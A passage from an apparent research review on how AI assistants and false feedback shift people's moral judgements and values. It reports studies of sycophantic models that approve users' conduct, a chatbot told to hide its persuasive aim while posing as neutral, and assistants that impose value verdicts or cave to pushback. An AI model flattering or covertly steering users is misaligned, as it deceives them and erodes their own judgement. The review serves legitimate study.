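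Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had, at least once, argued for the opposite of the view they had marked. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals. Even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, nearly a third of reversals went uncorrected. The researchers stayed neutral throughout, so the participants themselves did any persuading.

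Studies by other teams and on other topics have found similar results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers about matters such as life after death. Many participants justified the reversed answers, and their religious attitudes then moved toward those answers by more than one standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology.

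It is less clear why people defend a switched answer. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares two interpretations. People may be mistaken about what they chose, or they may have changed their choice without realising it. Only the second would be a change in what they endorse. One way to tell which has happened is to see what they choose later.

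In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), forty people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and they explained why they had picked it. When they later chose again from the same pairs, they stuck with their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no switch, but only 57% if there had been one.

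Falsely believing that they had chosen a face evidently affected people's later choices, beyond any effect of looking at the face for longer. In a second experiment, some participants spent ten seconds looking at a face they knew they had rejected. They went back to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who believed they had chosen the rejected face. But the researchers measured all of this in a single session. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also found an immediate change in preferences for faces, but according to Strandberg and colleagues it had disappeared a week later.

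### Having her explain it

An assistant might ask Ana, "Why does independence matter so much to you?" The question assumes that independence does matter to her and leaves her to find the reasons herself. It doesn't recommend any answer, and a good counsellor might ask it too.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether a change in someone's view is larger and lasts longer if they explain the view. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to rate 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Everyone had to read out and confirm each answer, and half also had to give their reasons. Participants could press a button to change an answer. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers then repeated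 the experiment with 232 people.

In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the share of answers that ended up on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original view, with the first experiment's figure listed first.

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
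| The tablet altered it and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

A week later, people still held the opposite view on more than 40% of the answers they had wrongly accepted. On accepted answers, people who had given reasons had shifted by about 20 points on average, and those who had only confirmed the answer had shifted by about 10.

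The second finding is less certain because, although the researchers randomly assigned people to give reasons or not, people chose which altered answers to accept. They were more likely to correct answers about views they held strongly, so the answers they accepted concerned weaker views to begin with, and the two groups may have accepted different sorts of answers. When all altered answers are counted, including the corrected ones, the alteration moved attitudes by about 12 or 13 points within minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. By that measure, giving reasons didn't add a statistically significant amount in either experiment. People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer didn't shift further, either. There is therefore good evidence that false feedback can change political attitudes for at least a week, but only suggestive evidence that explaining the false view makes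 the change larger.

Among participants who did correct an altered answer, those who took longer still shifted slightly towards the false view. The researchers had the impression that these people had often started to defend the answer before realising it was wrong. If Ana spends several minutes explaining why independence matters to her and then decides that it doesn't, some of the effect of explaining it may remain.

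Older evidence suggests that people persuade themselves by talking. In a 1954 study that Strandberg and colleagues describe, participants who argued aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, came to believe it more than participants who didn't. A well-known method in this area is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue against their own opinion, typically in an essay, and then check whether it has changed. But after a failed replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, reported "substantial concerns" about the method's reliability and found that many studies in the field had been too small. Because participants in choice-blindness experiments believe they are defending their own view, the failed replication doesn't refute those experiments, but it is a reason not to rely on the older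 studies.

### Did people really fail to notice?

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) seriously challenges the idea of choice blindness itself. The paper tested whether participants often notice a switch but don't mention it, perhaps because they are unsure of themselves or reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a trick. The researchers measured the pupils of 64 people choosing between photographs or faces on a screen, since pupils widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils widened after switches even when they said nothing, and the researchers concluded that most apparent choice blindness is hesitation about speaking up.

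Johansson and colleagues had earlier cited their own eye-tracking work, which found the opposite: pupils behaved the same way after an unreported switch as after no switch. The disagreement remains unresolved. The newer experiment didn't involve moral or political views. It also switched eight choices per person, while earlier ones usually switched two or three, and repeated switches are easier to notice.

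If the newer interpretation is right, some of the people in the park were only being polite when they defended the wrong side of an argument. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* offers some support for this. When people hadn't reported a switch in their financial choices, 62% of their explanations still fitted their first preference and only 20% implied a significant change of preference. Politeness less convincingly explains why views had moved a week later, when participants filled in a new survey on paper. Some participants might still have been trying to appear consistent.

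Even if the effects are real, Ana's situation differs from the experiments in important ways. The participants saw what looked like a record of their own answers and had almost no reason to doubt it. Ana would have only the assistant's word that she had always put independence first, and she knows that assistants make mistakes. Most of the experiments used policies or faces that participants had judged in seconds, while Ana has wanted to paint since before law school. None measured whether participants came to endorse one of their own desires. Strandberg and colleagues say that little is known about how false feedback about people's values would affect their later attitudes or behaviour.

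Other differences could make an assistant's influence stronger. Participants saw each false answer only once, whereas Ana might return to the same conversation for months. Strandberg and colleagues expect that further arguments for the new position would strengthen the change, though they didn't test this. They also found that people were most likely to correct a false answer when their original view was both extreme and confident. Someone who asks an assistant which of her desires to trust probably doesn't have a view like that.

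## What have experiments with chatbots found?

The choice-blindness researchers changed people's attitudes by showing them a false record of their own answers. In newer experiments, people talk or write with an AI system and then answer questions about values, conduct or policy. None of these experiments measures endorsement directly, but a few come fairly close by measuring how much weight people give to different values or whether they think they behaved well. Others measure what people did afterwards or what they think about public policy, which is weaker evidence about how Ana would come to see her wish to paint.

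### Giving more weight to ambition

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied AI systems instructed not to recommend anything. They gave each of 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone could take a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice. They then read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how closely each one resembled themselves, from 1 to 6.

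Everyone dealt with the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three chatbots received the same instructions, which told them to act as a "thinking partner" and make no recommendations, and didn't name any values. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

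The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that someone who rated everything highly would not appear to value everything more. They calculated a score for personal focus, the weight a person gives to values such as independence and achievement minus the weight they give to values such as tradition and concern for others. Personal focus rose more in people who talked with a chatbot than in people who only read, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These differences were between about a third and a half of the standard deviation of people's starting scores (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). By the third dilemma, they had shrunk almost to zero.

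Most of the rise came from achievement and status. Participants' raw ratings of their concern for others hardly changed, so they seem to have given ambition more weight without caring much less about anyone else. It isn't obvious which way this would push Ana, because painting and making partner are both personal ambitions, though a law firm offers more status than a studio.

A shift that fades within the hour could still matter if Ana writes her resignation letter during that hour. Such shifts can also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that changed people's reported value priorities by similar amounts, and the change from one 30-minute exercise was still detectable four weeks later. But those experimenters deliberately targeted particular values, for example by asking people to think of reasons for them, whereas here the shift occurred without anyone mentioning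 a value.

It is less clear that the AI caused it. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read a fixed text, and they had to put their thoughts into words. The models could also raise points that the text left out. Ten minutes of writing alone, or a chat with a friend, might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models share the priorities of Western, individualistic societies, which would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

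Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how much their priorities changed. So if Ana thought the assistant had been fair, that would be little evidence that it had not changed her priorities. Comparing users' final decisions might not reveal the influence either. Participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but people who had used the same model did not give more similar advice.

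All three dilemmas were about strangers, and the researchers ask what would happen if people discussed their own. Ana would probably talk for longer and reveal more, which might strengthen the effect, but she has also spent years thinking about painting and the law, which might weaken it.

### Judging right and wrong

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl studied its effect on moral judgement in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They found that it gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The answers still influenced people who read them, and who underestimated how much. Models have changed greatly since then, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

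*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated eight moderately bad acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, it discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

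The persuasive chatbot had instructions to present itself as neutral and hide its aim. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as the manager's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot raised factors such as foreseeable harm. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who had every kind of conversation and completed the follow-up.

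| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at a more lenient rating | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Aimed at a stricter rating | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| On an unrelated topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 people had at least one conversation aimed at leniency, and their ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

These figures may overstate the chatbot's influence. Ratings vary partly by chance, so someone who gives an unusually high or low rating will tend to give a less extreme one next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same direction they would have tended to move anyway. The average rating stayed steady after unrelated conversations, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could have cancelled out.

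Teng and colleagues respond by dividing the ratings from unrelated conversations into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly in the first few minutes, but the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

Two weeks later, high ratings had also fallen significantly after the unrelated conversations, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed since the first day. That casts doubt on the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over time, and it leaves the size of any lasting effect unclear.

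Dividing the ratings also can't show what an even-handed conversation would have done. Five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager might well moderate both harsh and lenient judgments without any steering. The comparison conversations don't test this because they never mentioned the manager. The researchers could have dealt with both problems by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every participant, but they did so only for ratings of exactly 5.

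The title refers to moral values, but the study found changes in people's ratings of particular acts. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot influenced those ratings only weakly and inconsistently. If people had become more lenient in general, they would probably have wanted less punishment too. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions targeted only the immorality ratings.

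The experimenters also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to change their mind. The experimenters would have learned more by asking participants whether they had noticed any attempt to influence them.

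It matters how advice changes a moral judgement. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons from deferring to it. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much. The researchers also varied the quality of the justifications, and people seldom adopted advice that came with bad ones, according to a summary in *Tailored to you* (2026). So people pay some attention to reasons, but this won't protect Ana much, because an assistant can give a good reason for either view of her wish to paint.

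### Feeling in the right

Suppose Ana has quarrelled with a colleague and feels an urge to apologise. She could endorse the urge as her conscience, or see it as a habit of placating people that she ought to resist. One set of experiments comes close to addressing this question of endorsement.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone. Each person then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, over eight rounds of messages. For half of them, the researchers told the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). For the rest, they told it to treat such actions as unreasonable, unjustified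 and unacceptable.

People who had talked with the approving model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, putting things right or changing something about themselves.

The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single AI reply. Approving replies increased participants' sense of being in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and reduced their willingness to repair things with the other person by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault when the AI had disapproved, compared with 50% when it had approved. One possible reason is that the approving replies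 were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, which is mildly reassuring, since people know more about their own lives and have had longer to form a view. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is hard to tell which model influenced people. The 25% is the difference between approval and disapproval. Approval may have made people more self-righteous, disapproval may have made them more contrite, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition would have been hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. So even if Ana's assistant avoids taking sides, she may think it agrees with her.

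In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply affected their judgement equally in both cases. In all the experiments, people rated the approving replies as better. Many described the approving model as "objective" or "honest", and the effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective.

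The approving model's behaviour was fairly realistic. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 commercial and open-weight models on advice questions and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may flatter people less.

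The experiments measured everything immediately after the conversation, so they don't show whether participants still felt they were in the right a week later, or whether they had apologised by then.

### Following the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether people act on advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to different kinds of conversation with GPT-4o. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice.

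That number is less striking when compared with the control group, where 59.5% said they had followed advice about their hobbies. Some people probably said yes out of politeness, and some had probably intended to do the thing anyway. Ana might tell an assistant that she needs a holiday, be told that it's a good idea, and truthfully report three weeks later that she took one. To measure how much the advice changed what people did, the researchers would have needed a group with similar problems that received different advice or none.

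People followed career advice least often of the three topics, at about 65%. But they were not significantly less likely to follow advice when more was at stake, as judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase was small, but this information came only from a questionnaire. An assistant that remembers a hundred conversations with Ana could tailor its advice far more closely.

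Overall, the model's sycophancy had no clear link with whether people followed its advice. When the researchers looked at particular kinds of sycophancy, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. They chose this analysis after seeing the data and had not varied flattery themselves, so the result is only weak evidence that flattery makes people more likely to follow advice.

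Following advice is also different from endorsing a desire. Ana could rest for a month, as the burnout reply suggests, and still regard the wish to paint as her own. The trial would have recorded a change in her behavior, even though her view of the wish stayed the same. She could also not act on the advice but decide that the wish was only a symptom, and the trial would have missed that change.

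People may want to use AI without endorsing that desire. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) described long-running studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Enjoying something isn't the same as endorsing the desire for it, but it would still be unsafe to assume that people who keep coming back to an assistant approve of wanting to.

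### Writing with a biased assistant

Some AI systems influence people by suggesting how to finish their sentences, without any conversation. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without AI help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

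Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which also reports a shift among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

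Most participants did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warning them about its bias made no meaningful difference. Rahman and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that reading the same suggestions as ordinary text had a smaller effect. That finding fits the older idea that people persuade themselves by putting a view into their own words, though the evidence for it is mixed.

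Ana might well use such a tool to write about herself, in a diary or a letter to a friend. If she types "I keep thinking about painting because" and the software offers "I'm exhausted", she can accept that explanation into her own sentence with one keystroke. But the experiments were about public issues, on which many people's opinions are fairly weak, so they don't show that autocomplete can change how someone explains a wish she has had for most of her life.

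### When persuasion is the goal

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive an AI can be at its most persuasive, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The AI moved people's ratings by about 13 points, compared with a conversation about something non-political. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

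The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This makes the result less relevant to Ana than its size suggests. A voter may not know most of the facts about a policy, and an AI can supply dozens in a few minutes. But Ana already knows most of the facts about her wish to paint and needs to decide how to regard them. An assistant might still overwhelm her with studies of burnout and stories of lawyers who regretted leaving, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

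The people in these experiments also didn't choose the subject. Ana would raise the subject herself, tell the assistant everything she thought relevant, and ask it to help her form a view. That could make her easier to influence than someone defending an opinion on a policy.

### Size, duration and awareness

The table lists the main results. The effects are measured on different scales, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger influence.

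| Study | What it measured | Was persuasion the AI's task? | Size | Duration | Users' awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities after advising strangers | No | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | Gone by the next task | Opinions of the AI didn't predict the shift |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of other people's wrongdoing | Yes, secretly | 0.4 points towards leniency and 1.3 towards strictness, out of 9 | Some change remained after two weeks, partly from regression | Not asked directly |
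| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right about one's own conflict | It had to approve or disapprove | 1 point out of 7 | Measured only straight afterwards | Many called the approving AI objective |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether people said they had followed advice | No, but it had to give advice | 75.6%, against 59.5% for hobby advice | Reported after two to three weeks | People knew an AI was advising them |
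| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes to public issues | It suggested biased text | About 0.5 points out of 5 | Measured after the writing task | Most didn't notice |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes to UK policies | Yes | About 13 points out of 100 | Measured straight afterwards | Not compared |

There is strong evidence that a conversation with an AI can, within minutes, change what people say about right and wrong, their own conduct or public policy. The evidence that these changes last is much weaker, mostly because few researchers checked. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that it is biased, doesn't seem to reduce its influence much. It is also unclear how well people notice this influence, because researchers have rarely asked them whether a particular conversation changed their minds and then compared their answers with how their views changed.

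### The missing experiment

No participants in these studies judged, both before and after talking with an AI, whether one of their own desires was an impulse to resist or something they valued. Such an experiment would be feasible, and it might work as follows.

Researchers would recruit people who have a recurring wish they are unsure about, such as taking up an instrument again or spending less time with a certain group of friends. Each person would describe the wish and then rate, from 0 to 100, how strong it is, how likely it is that stress or tiredness is causing it, whether it is theirs to act on or an impulse to resist, and how high it ranks among other things that matter to them. The third question measures endorsement. The others would show whether a chatbot's reply had changed the person's desire, beliefs or priorities instead.

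The researchers would then divide people at random into four groups:

- The first would talk with an assistant that treats the wish as a bias, as the burnout reply does.
- The second would talk with an assistant that treats it as a sign of what they value.
- The third would talk with an assistant that asks questions and offers no interpretation.
- The fourth would write about the wish alone for the same length of time.

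Both interpreting assistants would use only facts the person had already mentioned, so neither could influence the person more by supplying new information. Because chance would decide which interpretation each person heard, regression to the mean would affect all the groups equally. The group that wrote alone would show how much people's answers change just from thinking about the wish for longer.

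The main result would be the difference in endorsement between the first two groups. If their answers differed on the third question but were similar on the first two, the assistant would have changed what people endorsed without much changing what they wanted or believed. The researchers would ask again after two weeks and after three months, in a survey that didn't mention the conversation. They would also ask people whether the assistant had leaned one way and whether it had influenced them, and compare their answers with the measured shift.

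The experiment would need to be fairly large. Researchers need about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups. Detecting an effect of 0.4, similar to the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues found, would take about 100 people per group. An effect half that size would take about 400 per group, or 1,600 across the four groups, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

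It would be unethical to push people at random towards leaving a career or a marriage, so the researchers would have to use smaller wishes, and the results might not carry over to a decision like Ana's. They would also have to tell everyone afterwards that the assistant's interpretation had been chosen at random, as Cheng and colleagues did with their approving and disapproving models. Telling people earlier could affect their answers to the follow-up surveys, so the researchers would wait until after the last one, which could leave people with a false impression for three months. A shorter follow-up would be kinder but less informative. Either way, the researchers could ask the endorsement question once more after the explanation, to see whether people kept their new view of the wish once they knew how they had come to hold it.

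## How often do people ask an assistant to judge their values for them?

Experiments can show how a conversation affects people, but researchers recruit those people and give them a topic. Researchers have therefore turned to records of real conversations to learn how many people bring questions about their values to an assistant on their own, and how much they leave it to decide.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the broadest count. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, used an automatic classifier to search about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for people asking what they should do in their own lives. It found roughly 38,000 such conversations, or 6%. About a quarter of these concerned careers, so Ana's question is an ordinary one. But someone who asks whether to accept a job offer may only want help comparing salaries, so the share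 of people who want an assistant to tell them what they ought to value is presumably much smaller.

### Measuring a risk

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure something closer to that. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the assistant might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

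They call the second danger "value judgment distortion potential". It arises when users ask an assistant to make moral judgements or work out their own values for them, so that the assistant's values could replace theirs. In the paper's example, someone who thinks a forest matters for its ecology is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. While discussing the decision with an assistant, this person might unknowingly give in to the view that economic needs should come first, even though they still have all the facts right.

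The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the assistant's verdict usually can't be checked against the person's actual values. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This control gives any doctor the power to mislead a patient, but most patients come to no harm from it.

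The classifier rated each conversation at one of four levels. The examples for the lowest two are invented.

| Level | What happens | What a user might write |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify their own values and doesn't impose a judgement | "What would I be giving up either way?" |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say | "Do you think it's selfish to leave?" |
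| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgements, and the assistant decides what is right and wrong | "Tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate. To check the larger model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though on a four-level scale random guesses would come within one level at least half the time.

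Severe cases occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Severe and moderate cases together totaled 7,883 conversations, or about one in 190. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers use for illustration, there would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

These rates depend heavily on the mix of things people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

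Ana's question would probably not count towards the one in 190, because she asks once and the moderate level requires a user to ask regularly. The burnout reply might not count as a value judgement either. The classifier's instructions give "This is burnout" as an example of a factual claim about the user, which could distort her beliefs if the assistant stated it too confidently. The classifier could assess that claim and still miss the reply's suggestion that such a wish doesn't count.

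### What people asked for

The researchers used a tool called Clio to see what the 7,883 conversations were about without reading them. Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group. Most often, the assistant had judged somebody's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". The user's own conduct was also a common subject, but less common than other people. Most of these users therefore weren't asking which of their own desires to trust.

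Two groups of conversations came closer to that. In one, people asked about their spending, drinking, dating, gaming or careers. The assistant told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its language and rules as their own standards. In the other, people having affairs asked whether the affairs were justified. The assistant described the affairs as "choosing authenticity", for example, without asking what the user thought about fidelity. An assistant does the same thing when it tells Ana that painting is who she really is, but here the desire is one that many people would say they ought to resist.

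Users nearly always asked the assistant for a verdict and rarely pushed back. This is limited evidence of how readily people defer, because it follows partly from how the levels are defined. A conversation reaches the moderate level only if the user regularly asks for value judgements, and a user who argues is more likely to appear to have kept the final say, which would lower the rating.

The finding also relies on Clio's descriptions of groups and a model's estimates of how common each behaviour was. In the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. Anthropic acknowledges in the accompanying article that mistakes are also hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations behind a description.

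People argue more often across requests for guidance in general. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. If Ana objects to the burnout reply, the assistant may switch to the answer she seems to want. Anthropic has since trained newer models to do this less.

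### The harm that nobody reported

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The distorted actions included cases where people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found no distorted value judgements.

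This is weak evidence that such distortion is rare, because the method could detect only harm that users mentioned in the same conversation. Suppose an assistant persuades Ana that her wish to paint is a symptom, and she stays at the firm. If she regrets it five years later, she is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so. If she never regrets it, the assistant may have been right, or it may have changed the standard by which she judges the decision. Neither outcome would appear in the transcript. The researchers also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgement to test their classifier on, so they couldn't tell whether it would recognise one.

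### What users approved of

A separate dataset shows how users felt about these conversations. Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. The researchers applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 such conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. People who leave ratings aren't typical, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common any behavior is among users in general.

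Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and the same was true for value judgements and actions. People may like getting a clear verdict. But the data don't include how the same person would have rated a reply that returned the question to them. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, including parts unrelated to values.

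For this dataset, but not for the random sample, the researchers report a rating for conversations in which a value judgement was actually distorted. It was well below average. This is weak evidence that users notice the harm and rate it down, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, where regret was less common, got above-average ratings.

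The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose within sensitive subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. Newer models had come out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer people would have had reason to complain about broken code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

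If users approve of such conversations, a preference model trained on people's ratings might learn to favour them, which could affect how assistants develop. To test one such model, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a direct answer to a user who asks the assistant to settle a question of values. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not.

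The researchers used a procedure called best-of-N, in which the preference model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the outcome, so if it tended to score disempowering replies higher or lower than others, their share of the selected replies would rise or fall as N grew. That share hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore neither rewarded nor penalised the verdicts that users apparently liked.

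The test's prompts were artificial, and Opus labeled the replies unreliably. It sometimes gave different labels to replies that seemed equivalent, and sometimes labeled identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". Errors like these could hide a modest preference in either direction.

### Asking for an answer or for help thinking

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might do harm, while *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined how people word their requests, whether or not harm could follow. Its lead author, Myra Cheng, also led the experiments with approving and disapproving models. The paper calls an assistant an oracle when someone uses it as an authority on a subjective personal question. For each of four tasks, it pairs an oracle role with one that leaves the judgement to the user. The examples here are Ana's.

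| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep wanting to paint?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons a wish like this keeps coming back?" |
| Judging what is right or appropriate | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to leave?" | Deliberator: "What might different people say about leaving?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I quit?" | Strategist: "How could I find out whether I'd like painting full time?" |
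| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter" | Editor: "Make my letter shorter" |

Ana originally asked the assistant what to make of her wish, which is a request for an interpreter. If the assistant answers that the wish is only burnout, it also acts as an evaluator, though she didn't ask for that.

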